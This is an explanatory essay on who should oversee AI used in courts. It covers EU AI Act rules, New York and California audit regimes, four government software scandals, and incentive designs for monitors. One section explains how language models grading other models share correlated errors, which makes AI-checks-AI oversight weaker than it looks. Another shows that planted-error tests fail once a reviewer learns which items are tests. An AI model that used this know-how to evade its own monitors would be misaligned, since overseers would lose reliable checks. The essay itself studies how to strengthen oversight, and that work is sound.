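The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches its heaviest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Recital 61, part of the Act's introductory text, extends the high-risk category to out-of-court dispute resolution when the result has legal effects for the parties. It also says that final decisions "must remain a human-driven activity".

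The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of where the line falls:

| High-risk | Exempt | Outside the category |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment or its reasons | Sorting new claims by type | Transcribing a hearing |
| Choosing precedents to fit the facts | Improving the style of a judge's draft | Assigning cases by judges' workload |
| Suggesting text for repetitive claims | Checking a finished draft for facts it overlooks | Building a timeline from the evidence |

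Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts tools from the high-risk category if they perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for an assessment, improve work a human has finished, or run certain checks for unusual patterns in past decisions. A tool that only extracted flight details from passengers' claims could count as preparatory. Frankfurt's Frauke program also suggested passages for the ruling, and the Commission would consider the two functions together, so a tool like that would be high-risk today.

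A system that profiles people can never use the exemption, so a score that predicts how a defendant will behave doesn't qualify. For other tools, the developer decides whether the exemption applies, but must record its reasons and register the system. A regulator can later disagree.

The Commission's least convincing example is the timeline. It regards a program that arranges the evidence by date as merely organising material. But if the timeline leaves out an email in which an employer promised a worker promotion, the judge may never read it, and that omission could matter more than a clumsy sentence in a draft.

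The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. They are not legally binding, as the Portuguese law firm PLMJ (2026) points out, so courts don't have to accept the Commission's view. According to Cuatrecasas (2026), the draft excludes software that lawyers use from the court category because lawyers do not act on a court's behalf. The exclusion seems to apply even if a judge later copies a lawyer's AI-written brief into her ruling.

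The high-risk list also covers tools that help authorities evaluate evidence in a prosecution, and tools that employers use to decide on dismissals. It has no entry for planning permission, so a European version of the homeowner's plan check would probably escape these duties. A program that only applies a fixed scale that people wrote would probably escape them too, even if it could do as much harm as a program the Act covers, because the Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its output.

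### The oversight duty and the delay

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for some biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database.

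Article 14's requirements concern what a reviewer is able to do. A drafting tool with a clear warning and an easy way to reject the draft might well satisfy them even in a court where nobody ever rejected a draft.

None of this applies to courts yet. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed several of the AI Act's deadlines, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies.

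Software already in use when the high-risk rules take effect is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although developers and public authorities must bring systems meant for public authorities into line by 2 August 2030. A court that installs a drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the rules apply. A language model may change sooner than that, but someone would have to decide whether an update counts as significant.

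### Who could enforce the Act against a court

Each EU country must choose a market surveillance authority to check whether AI systems comply with the AI Act. For court software, this can be the data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, recommended its own members for the role, as gdpr.blog.hu's *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024) reports. Countries had to choose by August 2025. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* says that the final list, which covers every sector, may include judicial authorities.

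The EU's AI Office supervises many systems whose developer also built the underlying model, but not those for the administration of justice. If OpenAI sold a drafting tool to a Spanish court, the Spanish regulator would supervise it. If the regulator couldn't get the information it needed about the model, it could ask the AI Office, which would have 30 days to supply what it considered relevant.

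The regulator would have wide access to the developer's documents and to its training and testing data. It could see the source code only if it needed the code to assess compliance and other checks had not been enough. If the system broke the rules, the regulator could order the developer to correct or withdraw it, normally within 15 working days.

The regulator's power over the court itself is less certain. Under Article 74, this supervision "shall in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities". That plainly prevents a regulator from telling a judge how many months' notice to award. But a regulator that suspects nobody reads the drafts might ask for records of which ones each judge changed. It would need those records to check whether human oversight works, and a judge could reasonably object that an outside agency was inspecting how she decides cases. Nobody has tested the question,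 because the duties haven't started.

Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the regulator. Anyone harmed by a decision can also ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it. Neither step replaces an appeal. If the regulator withdrew a faulty notice program, workers who had already received too little would still have to ask a court for more.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

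New York City was the first place in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Its Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion, not courts, but it shows how compulsory audits work in practice. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias and the employer has given the required notices. Enforcement began in July 2023.

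The audit compares selection rates. If a program recommends 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 28/40, or 0.7. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool, though it may face a discrimination claim under other laws. The audits cover only race and gender, and they don't measure whether the program picks good candidates, so a program that chose people at random would score close to a perfect 1.

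For *Null Compliance*, student investigators checked 391 employers soon after enforcement began and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does so. An employer that says its managers always make up their own minds can conclude that it needs no audit.

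A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent breach. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had particular trouble when an employer did not disclose that it used AI.

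Complaints couldn't make up for this, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them won't complain about it. Those who did suspect it might not have got through, since three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. The city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

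The city is similarly weak at checking its own software. A further state audit in 2026 found that it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That may mean agencies are reporting more fully, or just that they are using more AI.

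### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two bills on independent assessments of AI. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) describes the standards as the first of their kind in the country. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, and SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

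Under earlier versions of AB 1405, auditors would enrol in a registry at the state's Government Operations Agency, and the public could report misconduct by auditors. The final text may differ. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost at $5 million to $10 million a year. The bill stalled in that committee in August 2025 but passed in 2026. A later draft also banned conflicts of interest, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

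The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes minimum standards for audits carried out under state statutes. On that reading, another law must first require the audit. Without such a law, a county court could keep using a risk score that nobody had examined, and a registered auditor would have no right to demand the records. The registry of auditors might still help a court that wanted an audit but didn't know whom to trust.

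### Four failures

Some of the best evidence on who notices a faulty system comes from four government scandals.

| | What the software did | Who suffered | Who raised the error early | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, UK | Kept the branch accounts that the Post Office used as evidence of theft | More than 900 people whom courts convicted | Branch managers, from 2000 | 19 years to a judgment against the system, 24 to a law quashing convictions |
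| Robodebt, Australia | Estimated people's fortnightly income and claimed that they owed money | About 433,000 benefit recipients | Government lawyers, in 2014 | 5 years to end the method |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Found fraud in unemployment claims and imposed penalties | At least 20,000 claimants | Claimants and their lawyers, soon after its launch in 2013 | 2 years to stop fully automatic findings, 9 to a settlement |
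| Childcare benefits, the Netherlands | Selected claims for officials to investigate | Tens of thousands of parents | Parents, a childcare agency and their lawyer, from 2014 | 5 years to a change in the case law, longer for compensation |

Only the Dutch system used machine learning. From 2013, a model trained on past claims ranked new ones by risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticised the model for treating foreign nationality as a risk factor. Horizon was an accounting system, and Robodebt and MiDAS applied rules that people had written. Those three might not count as AI under the EU's AI Act.

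Robodebt and MiDAS took over work from benefit officials, Dutch officials still decided the claims their model selected, and Horizon supplied figures to human prosecutors, judges and juries. None of these programs replaced a judge, so the cases are better evidence about oversight than about whether software can exercise judicial discretion.

Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but Robodebt took their yearly earnings from tax office records and divided them by 26. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Her yearly total was A$26,000, so the program counted A$1,000 of income in every fortnight. She then received a letter about a debt she didn't owe and had to find old payslips to disprove it. MiDAS made a similar mistake by spreading a claimant's quarterly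 earnings evenly over the weeks, as a federal appeals court described in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019).

Robodebt calculated its averages correctly, but the law didn't allow the government to base a debt on them, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. The Royal Commission on Robodebt reported in 2023 that the government's own lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began. The Dutch tax authority also ignored an internal legal adviser, who wrote in 2017 that it had treated parents unlawfully.

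### Why the courts were slow

Criminal courts wrongly convicted people on Horizon evidence even though the accused had lawyers and the prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and that evidence was in records that the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled. Seema Misra's defence argued at her trial in 2010 that Horizon might be at fault and asked for more data. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Post Office had also told many managers that nobody else was having trouble, so each missing sum looked like one person's dishonesty.

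That changed when 555 claimants sued together in *Bates v Post Office*. In December 2019 the judge found that the system had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024, because separate appeals would have taken years. In July 2025 the public inquiry reported, in the first volume of its findings, that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

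In Australia, a tribunal found the fault quickly, but its ruling had little effect. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled in March 2017 that an averaged income could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed its method, and other recipients couldn't cite the ruling because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero, which left the court nothing to decide. The government conceded Carney's point that November in another recipient's case, *Amato v Commonwealth*.

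For years, the highest Dutch administrative court, part of the Council of State, held that the law required the tax authority to reclaim a parent's entire childcare benefit if she could not prove she had paid her full share of the costs. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove she had paid €200 of her own share had to repay the whole €10,000. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the repayment could be proportionate, although the statute had not changed. *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of a parliamentary committee, blamed the administrative courts along with ministers, officials and parliament, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

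This complicates the argument that a human with discretion will notice when a rule produces bad results. The judges could see individual families the rule had ruined, but for years they thought they had no power to depart from it. They later concluded that they had always had that power.

### Which overseers acted

The people who had to pay the money were among the first to notice that something was wrong. They had facts that the software lacked, such as their own payslips, but little power. They made progress when they found someone who could compare many cases. In Britain, *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven Post Office branch managers in 2009, and the group lawsuit later forced the Post Office to disclose records. In the Netherlands, one lawyer represented many families from the same childcare agency, and two journalists and two members of parliament kept asking for documents.

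Official watchdogs did less than their powers might suggest. Australia's Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 and recommended improvements but did not find it unlawful. The Royal Commission later found that government departments had misled his office about their legal advice. Also in 2017, the Dutch ombudsman recommended compensation for more than 200 families, but he couldn't order it, and the families waited over two years for it.

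Michigan was the quickest to stop its automatic findings. Lawyers for claimants and a trade union had sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency brought staff back into the process that summer. It reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made alone and reversed about 93 per cent of them. About 44 per cent of a further group, in which staff had played some part, were also wrong. Compensation took much longer, because Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claims for damages only in 2022, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state then settled for $20 million.

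The public inquiries came last, after each system's central fault was already known. Their strength was that they could demand internal emails and question ministers, which is how the public learned who had known what. For the victims, the lawsuits and changes in the law mattered more than the inquiries.

Four scandals are a poor sample of faulty systems, however. Suppose 100 government programs each contain a serious error. Auditors and regulators find 60 of the errors within months, and the agencies fix them without publicity. Journalists expose 5 after a long fight, and nobody ever discovers the other 35. Someone who studied only public inquiries would see just the 5 and conclude that only journalists catch errors. Because errors fixed within a month don't lead to public inquiries, she would also overestimate how long correction usually takes.

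Each of the errors that came to light also produced a demand for money or a criminal charge that the victim knew was false. A worker whose notice award is half a month short gets no such signal, and neither does an applicant rejected by a hiring program, so they would rarely complain even if such errors were common.

Learning about those faults requires examining systems that nobody has complained about, preferably chosen at random. New York's comptroller did something close to this when his staff rechecked the 32 companies that city officials had already reviewed. No scandal had prompted the check, but his staff found 16 more apparent breaches than the officials had.

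## Who oversees the overseers

When New York's comptroller rechecked the city's enforcement of its hiring law, his staff were overseeing the overseers. His staff may need a checker too, and so may whoever checks them. If every checker needs one, the chain either never ends or ends with someone nobody checks.

A chain of overseers need not add much work. Suppose a court's software drafts 1,000 notice awards and judges review them all. An auditor rechecks 100 of the reviews, a regulator rechecks 10 of the auditor's results, and a parliamentary committee rechecks 1 of the regulator's. That adds only 111 checks. But if the committee is careless, or wants the software to succeed because it approved the budget, there is nobody above it to notice.

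### Guards in a circle

The Roman satirist Juvenal warned husbands that the guards they set over their wives would need guarding too. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) thought this too pessimistic. He agreed that an endless supply of guardians "is not usually available", but argued that three might be enough. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard is watched.

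A court system could try something similar. An auditor could test the software and the judges who review its drafts. A judicial council, the body that appoints or disciplines judges in many countries, could inspect the auditor's work. An appeal court could hear challenges to the council's decisions, and the auditor could test how the appeal judges use software.

Hurwicz acknowledged that the circle works only if watching people makes them behave honestly. He thought some officials would behave honestly without being watched because they believe in the rules, and he called them "intervenors" if they could also discipline others. Self-interest can sometimes lead officials to discipline others too. In his example, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials then ran a sting operation, which helped their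 careers and protected them from blame.

Hurwicz also suggested that voters could be the last guardians, because they can vote out elected supervisors who tolerate corruption. But voters are a weak last resort for people in court. Few would change their vote because awards to dismissed workers were half a month short, and some would willingly tolerate software that jailed too many suspects.

In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) objects that guards in a circle can collude, partly because each has some indirect power over the guard who watches him. He models a chain in which each monitor investigates the previous monitor's accusation and can take a bribe to hide what he finds. To make honesty worth more than the bribe, the reward for exposing someone must be at least as large as the fine that person would face. But a large reward also tempts the monitor to invent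 an accusation, so the fine for lying must exceed the reward.

In a simplified version, suppose the reward is $100 and an investigation uncovers a false accusation four times in five. The fine must then be at least $125 to deter lying, since 0.8 × 125 = 100. The next monitor needs a reward of at least $125 to refuse a bribe, so his own fine for lying must be about $156. Ten links after the $100 reward, the reward would have to be about $930.

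Strulovici proves that if investigations sometimes fail and nobody has any scruples, limited rewards can't keep a chain of overseers honest. Most auditors and judges do have scruples, and he takes the result to show how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour. But collusion doesn't require bribes, since an auditor who hopes for more work and a council that chose the software both benefit if the audit finds nothing.

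### Planting errors to test the reviewer

A court can also test its reviewers with cases whose answers it already knows. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, the economist David Rahman (2012) worked out when such tests can give a monitor good reason to do the job properly.

In a draft of the same article, Rahman (2010) begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant, and Bob, whom she pays to compare the till with each night's bills. Only Bob knows whether he has counted the money. If Ann pays him a flat wage, he can skip the count. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one every night without looking. Rahman's solution has three steps:

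1. On some nights, Ann secretly takes money from the till.
2. Bob reports whether the till matches the bills.
3. If Ann took money, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. If she took none, she pays him only if he reports no mismatch.

Bob now has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

Suppose a court employs a lawyer to check drafts before a judge sees them, and reading a draft properly takes effort she values at £20. The court tests her with drafts it has already verified, one in ten of which contains a planted error. Under Rahman's formula, the court pays her £20/0.9, or £22.22, for each correct test draft she approves, and £20/0.1, or £200, for each planted error she catches.

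| What the lawyer does | Average pay per test draft | Cost of her effort | What she gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every draft | £40 | £20 | £20 |
| Approves everything unread | £20 | £0 | £20 |
| Rejects everything unread | £20 | £0 | £20 |

At these rates she does equally well whether she reads or not, so slightly higher payments would make reading the better choice. The court has to include correct drafts in the test, because otherwise a lawyer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

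She must not be able to tell test drafts from real ones, so she has to read them all. If only a tenth of her files are tests, the payments must be ten times as large to cover the extra work, and finding a single planted error would earn her £2,000. Rahman acknowledges that real employers may not be able to pay such sums.

Paying judges by results would also threaten their independence. For them, planted errors are better used to give feedback and to measure how well review works. If a judge caught 20 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate would probably be between 26 and 54 per cent. If ten judges together caught 200 of 500, the range for the group would narrow to 36 to 44 per cent. The correct test drafts would show how often judges overturn good recommendations, which a court also needs to know to judge whether review reduces errors. Court staff would have to remove every planted draft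 before it reached a litigant.

Other organisations already do this. Rahman cites American airport security, which puts images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens, and police departments that dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

Rahman also has an answer to the regress. If a reviewer takes a shortcut, such as skimming, and it misses some kind of error, planting that kind of error in a draft will expose the shortcut. A shortcut that no planted error could expose would produce the same reports as careful reading whatever errors the drafts contained, so it would catch those errors just as well.

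Testing with planted errors requires someone to know the right answer and think of the right test. A court could plant an invented precedent, a record that gives a worker eight years of service instead of eighteen, or a summary that omits an important email. But it couldn't plant an award of fourteen months as an error unless everyone agreed that fourteen was wrong.

The test also fails if somebody tells the reviewer which drafts are fake, as Rahman admits. The choice of tester therefore matters. The software's developer might plant only obvious errors to make the court's review look effective, and so might a court manager who saves money when drafts go through quickly. An outside auditor would be a better choice, and could give the judicial council a sealed list of the planted errors in advance so that nobody could change it later.

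### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that changing an auditor's incentives can work. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories that had to commission a yearly pollution audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

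The state certified the auditors, limited them to three years in a row at any one factory, and could withdraw certification for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors presumably skipped measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

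- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

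Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories that did not choose or pay them, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest people.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

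Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, a factory could still pay its randomly assigned auditor on the side. Without random assignment, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

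Much of this could apply to court software. Gujarat's auditors were certified and still filed false reports, so a register like California's may achieve little if developers can choose the most lenient auditor on it. A court system could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund. A second auditor could then check a sample of the results, for example by recalculating how many defendants with a 30 per cent score missed court.

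Rechecking a notice award is harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because two honest lawyers could disagree about the right award. There may also be too few qualified auditors for random assignment to make much difference. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and far fewer may be able to test a court's language model.

The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish factories, up to cutting off their electricity. An honest audit of court software would help litigants much less if nobody had to act on it.

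### When two checks count as one

The engineering colleges in Gujarat took their own samples. If they had copied the auditor's figures, their agreement would have meant nothing.

Suppose a judge and an auditor each miss 20 per cent of errors, and the software produces 100 wrong rulings. The judge misses 20 of them. If the auditor's mistakes are unrelated to hers, he misses a fifth of those 20, so 4 wrong rulings get past both. If he misses the same 20 she does, his check costs money without catching any more errors.

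Statisticians can express this as the number of independent checkers that a group is worth:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of checkers and r is the average correlation between their errors. Ten checkers are equivalent to ten independent checkers if r is 0, but to only one if r is 1.

Correlation between graders matters for plans to have one AI system check another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models that were grading other systems' answers. Even at that correlation, the ten models were worth only about 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)).

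Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a worse result with nine models from seven model families. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 91 per cent of the time.

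Adding more models would hardly help, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. On two similar tests, the best model beat the majority.

These were not legal rulings, and newer models have replaced several of those on Kohli's panel. But more capable models may not be more independent checkers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports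 the same trend and warns that people may rely more on AI checkers just as the checkers' mistakes become more alike.

Using a different kind of software may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialised "decision models" at grading work against set criteria. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these may not have been errors, since the human graders whose answers were used as the standard disagreed with one another.

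Suppose a court uses one company's model to draft 1,000 rulings and another's to check them, and 50 drafts are wrong. If the checker misses 20 per cent of errors, independently of how the first model made them, 10 wrong rulings get through. If 25 of the errors instead come from a flaw that both models share, the checker misses all of those and a fifth of the rest, so 30 wrong rulings get through, and the court's records would list each one as approved by two systems.

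A court could test for this problem before it affects anyone by giving the same 100 planted errors to the checking model and a human reviewer. If each misses 20 and their mistakes are independent, about 4 errors should get past both. If 15 get past both, the court has much less protection than it thought. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples.

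The court can also make checks more independent by giving the reviewer the original emails instead of the drafting model's summary.

### Who controls the court's software

Oversight also gives the overseer power. In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, Winter (2022) thinks AI could reduce discrimination in bail decisions and make the choices behind them more visible to the public. He worries more about the courts' independence if software could match human judges in every part of their work.

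Courts without human judges would have less democratic legitimacy, he argues, and legislatures would use this to justify more specific laws that left the software little discretion. The public would then blame the legislature for unpopular rulings, because it had written the laws and chosen the system. Even politicians who believed in independent courts would feel pressure to tighten their control. Minorities would have the most to lose, since an independent court can protect them from a hostile majority.

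Winter does not claim that this is certain. He also sees a possible benefit, because people might focus less on sensational cases and more on the laws that govern thousands of ordinary ones.

A government could gain influence over judges with less advanced software. Today, a justice minister who wanted to reduce notice awards would have to change the law or persuade hundreds of judges. If those judges all started from drafts written by the ministry's model, an official could add one line to the model's instructions, perhaps to be cautious about rewarding long service. Awards might then fall across the country without any public debate. The judges could still change the drafts, but each would see only her own cases and might not notice the wider trend. The judiciary could guard against this by controlling the instructions itself and publishing every change.

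### China's alerts and France's ban

Software can also supervise judges. Some Chinese courts use systems that compare a judge's decision with similar cases and raise an alert if it departs too far from them. In an opinion of December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court listed such "deviation" warnings among the uses of AI it wanted to develop. Under the same opinion, AI may only assist judges, who can decline its help. Earlier that year, however, the South China Morning Post had reported that judges who rejected the software's recommendation had to explain why in writing.

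An alert could expose a judge who took a bribe or typed the wrong number. It would also flag the salesman's award in *Johnson v. James Western Star*, which was far above what a simple formula predicted. The software can detect that an award is unusual, but not necessarily whether it is wrong.

The effect of an alert therefore depends on who receives it. If only the judge sees it, she can reconsider the award and keep it if her reasons still seem good. If it also goes to a superior who influences her promotion, she has a personal reason to stay close to the average. Other judges will also stay close to it, so unusual awards will look even stranger in future comparisons.

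France, by contrast, has restricted the analysis of individual judges' decisions. In 2016 the lawyer Michaël Benesty helped launch a website, Supra Legem, that showed large differences in how often individual administrative judges rejected appeals against deportation orders. A law of March 2019 then prohibited anyone from reusing the identities of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional behaviour, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. The Constitutional Council accepted the ban, partly because litigants could use such profiles to put pressure on judges or to choose their court.

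The ban protects judges from campaigns based on crude statistics. A judge who hears the weakest asylum claims might look harsh even if she decided every one correctly. But the ban also makes real unfairness riskier to investigate. Researchers found the 83-point gap between two Miami asylum judges by comparing individual judges' records, and a French study that did this with named judges might now be a crime.

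An auditor of court software faces the same dilemma, because she needs to know whether particular judges approve every draft. One solution would be to give her a code number for each judge and let only the judicial council connect the numbers to names. She could then publish how much the judges differ without exposing anyone. If one judge had approved 2,000 drafts without changes, the council could identify the judge and ask why.

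### Comparing the possible overseers

The candidates differ in what they can see, what they understand, whose interests they might protect and whether they can stop a faulty system. Details vary between countries, so this comparison is approximate.

| Overseer | Access | Independence | Expertise | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal courts | The files of cases that someone appeals | Usually strong, but weaker if they use the same software | Strong on law, weaker on statistics | Can reverse rulings and may declare a use unlawful |
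| Judicial councils | Potentially all court records, including overrides | Depends on who appoints them and who chose the software | Strong on how courts work | Strong where they run the courts |
| Legislatures | Can demand documents and witnesses | Answer to voters, but may have paid for the software | General | Can ban the software, usually slowly |
| Independent auditors | Whatever a law or contract allows | Good if someone else assigns and pays them | Strong on testing | Usually none |
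| The press | Leaks, interviews and public records | Usually strong | Varies | None, but can put pressure on those who have it |
| Litigants | The facts of their own cases | Free of the court, but want to win | Low without a lawyer | Only by persuading a court or regulator |

No overseer is strong on every criterion. In the four public failures, victims usually knew something was wrong long before anyone with the power to stop the system acted. An auditor might find the pattern sooner than the victims could, but would have to persuade someone else to act on it.

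A judicial council seems the best body to hold the power to suspend court software, since it can see all the records and is less likely than a minister to want a particular result. This holds only if the council is independent. In Poland, a 2017 law let parliament choose the judges on its judicial council, and European courts later found that the council was not sufficiently independent of politicians. A council that bought the software would also have an interest in defending it.

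The council should therefore not choose or pay the auditor. A court system could assign auditors at random, as in Gujarat, and give them a legal right to the records. It could publish their reports so that journalists and litigants could read them. If an auditor reported a serious fault, the council would have, say, thirty days to suspend the software or publish its reasons for continuing to use it. Anyone whose case the software affected could then challenge those reasons in an appeal court.

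The legislature would still set the rules and the budget, but it would have no access to individual judges' records. Its main job would be to act when the others failed, for example by correcting hundreds of old rulings at once. The appeal court would have to hear challenges to the software without using it.
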